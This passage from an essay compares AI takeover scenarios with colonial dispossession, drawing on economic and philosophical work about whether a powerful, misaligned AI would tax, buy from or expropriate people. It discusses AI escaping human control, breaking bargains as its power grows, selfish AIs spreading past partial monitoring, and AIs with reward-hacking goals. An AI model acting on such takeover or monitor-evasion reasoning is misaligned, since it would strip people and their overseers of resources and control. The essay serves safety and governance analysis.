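The economist Thompson (2026) is more hopeful in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*. Thompson imagines an AI that is far stronger than people, cares nothing for them, and wants to make paperclips. To make them it needs zinc, which people own. Thompson argues that even this AI would rarely gain by taking everything.

If people can punish theft without too much loss to themselves, the AI buys the zinc. If it is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, people can move their production to a rival that takes less. If people cannot leave, a patient AI still takes only part of what they make, because people with nothing left would produce less. This last argument comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who used it to explain why a secure ruler taxes the people a passing bandit would rob.

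Suppose the AI gets $S$ by taking everything now and $F$ in every later period, when people produce little. By taxing, it gets $T$ in every period, including the first. With a discount factor of $\delta$, taxing pays if

$$\delta(S-F) \geq S-T.$$

With invented values of 100 for $S$, 40 for $T$ and 10 for $F$, the AI taxes if $\delta$ is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects AIs to be patient because software does not age and can run from backup copies. He warns that building short-sighted AIs, which some safety researchers favor, could make a powerful one more likely to plunder.

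This works for zinc that people have yet to mine, but land is worth something even if nobody works it. Suppose an AI could put its own machines on the land and earn 50 in every later period. $F$ is now 50, more than the 40 it would get by taxing, and the condition becomes $50\delta \geq 60$, which no discount factor below 1 satisfies. A more patient AI now has more reason to take the land, because it cares more about the additional 10 in each later period. Argentina's land subscribers also took a long view, since they expected the pampas to be valuable for generations.

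In Thompson's bleakest case, an AI has only one chance to take anything. People respond by producing only enough to live on, so a somewhat patient AI has to pay them in advance to produce more. The idea comes from Peter Leeson's research on how producers in west central Africa traded with bandits. The argument depends on people having little worth stealing until the AI pays. The palawa also produced little beyond what they needed, but their hunting grounds already existed, so settlers could take the land without paying anyone to produce it.

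Competition between AIs has a similar limit. Andean runaways found protectors because ranchers and officials wanted workers. Mohseni shows that rival AIs would bid people's share up to $1-\theta$ but no higher, so competition gives people nothing once $\theta$ reaches 1.

Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people and has no interest in their resources. It would have little reason to steal but might do great damage as a side effect of its activities, like a polluting factory. People could pay it to stop, but only with something it valued, which is hard to find if it needs nothing from them. Thompson's model applies well to a ruler who lives on tribute, but much less well to a settler, who gains by using the land himself.

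### Rising power and broken promises

AI capabilities may also grow much faster than the power of any colony did. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein considers an AI with roughly human abilities and goals that conflict with ours. As in the model of buying or fighting for native land, he reasons that two sides can usually find a deal if they agree about their chances in a war. He thinks humans and AI are likely to disagree about those chances, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and there has never been a war of this kind to learn from.

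The harder problem is commitment. If the AI is becoming stronger, people cannot trust it to keep terms that it could later improve by force. The United States broke the Fort Laramie treaty in this way when it wanted the Black Hills. Goldstein argues that sudden jumps in ability are especially dangerous, because gradual change leaves time to adjust the bargain. Some bargains would themselves shift power, such as one that weakened the AI by giving it an off switch or strengthened it by letting it improve itself. Calfucurá objected to a garrison at Choele Choel for a similar reason, since whoever held the island could threaten the route to Chile.

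Mohseni shows that this can make people stop AI development even when both sides could gain by continuing. People would let development continue if the AI could guarantee them a large enough share later, but without that guarantee, stopping may be their best choice. Any mechanism for holding an AI to its promises is therefore most useful if people build it while they can still stop development. It also has to bind an AI that may later be better than its makers at finding loopholes.

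Red Cloud took a similar precaution by refusing to sign until the army had left its forts. Goldstein suggests dealing with the cause more directly by capping increases in AI capabilities, though the Lakota had no way to cap the growth of the United States.

Goldstein excludes AIs that are vastly stronger than people. He compares them to a person stepping on an anthill, who has no reason to bargain because the ants can do almost no harm. His analysis therefore covers the period before AIs become that strong, which might be short but is also when people could do most about their position.

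### Trading with AIs under the law

One way to encourage peace during that period is to give AIs something to lose. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations already can. They argue that an AI with these rights could gain more from many small trades with people than from a war. The rights are meant to protect people, whether or not AIs have interests that deserve protection for their own sake.

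Trade did help keep the peace between Acadians and Mi'kmaq, and between Auckland's townspeople and the Māori farmers who fed them. But the gains from trade shrink as one side stops needing the other. Salib and Goldstein accept this and exclude from their argument the most capable AIs, which "may simply not need anything from humans".

Property rights also allow land to be transferred peacefully and completely. The Crown bought two-thirds of New Zealand. An AI that could own property might outbid people for land, electricity and metals without breaking any law. People who owned these things could become rich by selling or renting them, and the economist Robin Hanson has argued that humans could live on such income. People without property would face higher prices.

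If many AIs bid against each other and the law protected anyone who refused to sell, human owners would do much better than the native nations that could legally sell only to the US government. Mohseni asks who would enforce that law after people had lost their leverage. Either another AI would have to enforce it, in which case that AI's concern for people would matter, or the bidding AIs would need a built-in restraint, which is a kind of alignment.

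### Whether an independent AI would leave people alone

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) also supports legal rights for AIs. In the discussion that follows the essay, Barnett argues that an AI that no longer needs people has less reason to harm them, because people become less of an obstacle as they become less important to the economy. Barnett compares them with today's hunter-gatherers, who seldom interfere with anyone's plans.

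The palawa were hunter-gatherers too. In 1815 they were no threat to the British hold on Tasmania, but they lived on its best pasture. The settlers had less reason to fear them because they were weak, but the pasture was just as valuable. Barnett's argument works for an AI that could get what it wanted elsewhere, and Mohseni agrees that people would lose nothing in that case.

Barnett recognizes that humans kill many wild animals simply by clearing forests, but expects AIs to treat people better for three reasons. People can negotiate and keep agreements, which animals cannot. Today's AIs might support rules that protect weaker agents, because newer AIs may surpass them. People might also use technology to improve their own abilities and so remain part of the economy.

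The ability to negotiate did not protect native peoples very well. The Cherokees adopted a written constitution, printed a newspaper in their own language and won their case in the US Supreme Court, but the army still drove them west.

Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher who debated the essay with Barnett, doubts the argument about rules. He argues that most humans follow social norms because they care deeply what others think of them. An AI might not care, and would then follow a rule only if somebody could enforce it. Barnett answers that norms such as respect for property spread because they work, so rational AIs should adopt them too. This seems right for the norms AIs need to deal with one another, but those norms may not protect people, since settlers respected one another's property while taking native land.

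Byrnes adds that a bargain can amount to extortion. People might accept terrible terms because the alternative is worse, as some Lakota did when they signed away the Black Hills after Congress cut off their food. Barnett replies that AI would make the economy so productive that people would still end up better off than if AI had never existed, perhaps with a comfortable retirement. That could happen, but bargaining does not guarantee it. In Mohseni's model, each side can count only on what it would get without a deal.

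### The argument from plenty

Another reason for hope is that the solar system contains far more energy and material than people use. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) argues that this abundance would not lead an AI to leave the Earth its share. The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's wealth, then about $170 billion, would be $77. He could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but being rich does not give him a reason to.

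The same essay discusses comparative advantage, the principle that a country can gain from trade even if it is worse at making everything. The principle assumes that the weaker party will survive and keep its land. Yudkowsky says of Native Americans, "Their labor wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on." If a family on a farm can supply goods worth $10 an hour and a machine on the same farm could supply goods worth $50, a stronger party gains more by trading with the family than by ignoring it, but gains the most by taking the farm.

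The reply about sunlight holds for an AI that values every unit of energy equally. As such an AI becomes richer, the Earth's share of its wealth shrinks, but the amount it gives up by sparing the Earth stays the same. If each additional unit of energy were less useful to it than the last, even slight concern for people might be enough to protect them.

Some AIs may want very little. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* argues that training might produce unintended goals that developers could easily satisfy, such as a desire for high scores from a grader. Yudkowsky expects such AIs to offer little protection, because companies would replace an undemanding AI with one that worked harder and earned more. A contented AI might also build ambitious ones to serve it. Similarly, frontier settlers who were happy with one farm did not stop others from wanting farms of their own.

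Both arguments have some force. How hard a system works on its tasks is different from how much it wants for itself, and developers may be able to build hardworking AIs with limited goals. But people would need every powerful AI to have such limits, which is a much stronger requirement than needing one that does.

Material abundance would also not satisfy people who want a say in what happens. Mohseni agrees with Barnett that people who care only about consumption take few resources to satisfy. If they also want to be able to correct the AI, it has to care about them enough to accept correction, even if its own goals are limited. The Sioux likewise refused money in place of the Black Hills.

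### How much AI still depends on people

Today's AI depends almost completely on human work. People build the data centers, run the power plants and mine the metals. Chipmaking is especially hard for an AI to take over. One company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and it buys parts from thousands of suppliers.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect this physical side of the economy to hold AI back the longest. In their model, production needs both thinking and equipment, and neither can replace the other. As AI makes thinking cheap, computers and robots become the scarce input. Manual workers might gain for a time in this model, because their work may take longer to automate than mental work.

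Much of the necessary knowledge is also unwritten. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that engineers who make chips or run the electrical grid learn a great deal through apprenticeship, and that other organizations struggle to copy what they know. An AI that got rid of these people before proving it could replace them would risk its own survival.

This is a good argument against a sudden break with humanity. It is weaker against gradual replacement, since companies can test robots and automated factories while people are still there to fix mistakes. Australian station owners put up fences and trap yards while they still employed the stockmen the equipment would replace.

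The milestone Ajeya Cotra (2026) proposes in *Self-sufficient AI* is a population of AIs with the factories and robots it would need to keep growing if every human died. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organization METR, thinks this could plausibly happen within five to ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debates her in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, thinks it might never happen. They disagree partly about robots and about how much unwritten knowledge matters.

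Even a self-sufficient AI might have some reason to bargain. If it could survive without people but would lose 90 percent of its output, its $\theta$ would be only 0.1. In the worked example, exchange could keep people at their old standard of living until the AI became eight times as productive on its own. Self-sufficiency matters because the AI's survival would no longer depend on people, but people could keep most of their leverage for years afterward.

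Only a few people might have that leverage. An AI could need chip engineers and electricians but no one else, and sustaining a small workforce would take a tiny share of the world's resources. In California, John Bidwell protected the Mechoopda who worked on his ranch but not their neighbors.

People could lose influence without any dispute with an AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that governments and economies have served human interests partly because they needed human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over those roles, institutions could stop serving people even if nobody intends to harm them. Cattle-station workers in northern Australia lost their jobs in this piecemeal way, as each owner bought machinery or hired someone else for ordinary business reasons.

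### Where the comparison with settlers fails

In *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, Claire Zabel (2026) compares the Mexica (often called Aztecs), the Māori and Aboriginal Australians, partly with AI in mind. Zabel, who writes as an amateur, concludes that a weaker people does better if the gap in technology is small and it quickly adopts its opponents' tools. It also helps to act together, to understand the newcomers, and to show that it could harm them, without provoking revenge. But even with centuries of hindsight, Zabel cannot tell what the Mexica should have done.

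A commenter answers that they should have allied with Spain early, as the neighboring Tlaxcalans did. The Tlaxcalans kept the right to bear arms and escaped some tribute. But their success is weak evidence of how settlers would treat an ally, because Spain wanted subjects in Mexico who would work and pay. Sayhueque was just as loyal to Argentina, but its army invaded his country once the government wanted the land. Zabel's advice is sensible, but how much it helps depends on what the stronger side wants, which the comparison mostly leaves out.

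Adopting the newcomers' tools would also be riskier with AI. A Māori fighter who bought a musket did not have to worry about its loyalty, because it had no goals of its own. People who relied on one AI to protect them from another would have to be sure that the two did not share the same goals.

People have a large advantage over every native people in this history because they are building the AI themselves. The palawa could not choose which colonists came or what those colonists valued, but AI developers can train a system, test it and decline to release it. In terms of Mohseni's model, people can work directly on $\alpha$ while $\theta$ is still low.

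Developers cannot yet reliably make an AI pursue human well-being. It may instead learn to pursue something they can measure. In the model, suppose an AI gives 90 percent of its weight to such a measure, and the measure reflects only half of any change in human well-being. The AI then bargains like one with an alignment of about 0.82. That would be plenty for a weak AI but far too little for a very capable one that no longer needed people.

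The best time to act may also be when it seems least necessary, as it was for the palawa before 1815. AI companies and governments are in a better position, because they can see the problem coming and slow down without a war. But whoever stops first is at a disadvantage, much as each Indigenous chief in Argentina had more to gain from his own rations than from a joint defense.

AI can multiply far faster than settlers did. Tasmania's colonial population grew fast enough in the 1820s to double in a little over seven years. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used for leading AI models doubles every six months. Copying a trained AI takes very little time once there is a computer to run it on, so the supply of chips and electricity limits how fast AI can multiply.

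That limit is easier to control than migration was. Settlers came from millions of families, and raiders could frighten away only some of them. Advanced chips come from a small number of factories, so governments could restrict how many more go into service if they agreed to do so. They would lose this leverage if AIs could build their own chip factories.

Fast copying also affects which AIs become common. Suppose some AIs leave people a fifth of their resources and other, selfish AIs leave them nothing. Mohseni shows that the selfish AIs spread unless they expect to lose at least a fifth of their resources to penalties. If monitors catch half of them and take 30 percent of their resources, the expected loss is only 15 percent, so the selfish AIs still spread. If AIs also do the monitoring, the number of honest monitors falls as selfish AIs become more common. The parliamentary committee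 of 1837 saw the same danger in letting colonial legislatures judge disputes between settlers and native people.

AIs may not want the same places that people do. Settlers' sheep needed the grasslands where the palawa hunted, but solar panels can stand in a desert and some machines could work in space. Acadia is the hopeful precedent, because settlers there farmed the marshes and left the woods to the Mi'kmaq. But AI developers already want cheap electricity, water for cooling and sites near cities, and the easiest resources to reach are the ones people already use.

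An AI could also be more dangerous than any settler because its needs differ from those of humans. Settlers had to breathe the air and eat food grown in the soil, so they kept the land fit for human life, and native survivors could live there too. An AI that needed neither could let the air or the climate deteriorate without harming itself. On the other hand, AI does not accidentally bring anything like the diseases that halved the palawa population even apart from war, so people would begin any dispute with their numbers intact.

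An AI that had outgrown human control would have no imperial government above it. Lord Glenelg could order a governor to give land back to the Xhosa, and much later native peoples won cases in courts that their conquerors had set up. Those protections depended on people who had power over the settlers or who came to care about the settlers' victims. Rival AIs might sometimes help humans, as rival empires sometimes helped native peoples, but AIs copied from the same model might not be rivals. Help from rival empires was also unreliable, since Britain abandoned its native allies whenever it valued peace with the Americans more.

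For now, human governments have roughly the power over AI companies that London once had over its colonies. They can inspect the companies, withhold permission and make developers pay for the damage they cause. London lost control of the American colonists in a war, and it gave up most of its control over New Zealand's settlers because governing them had become too expensive.
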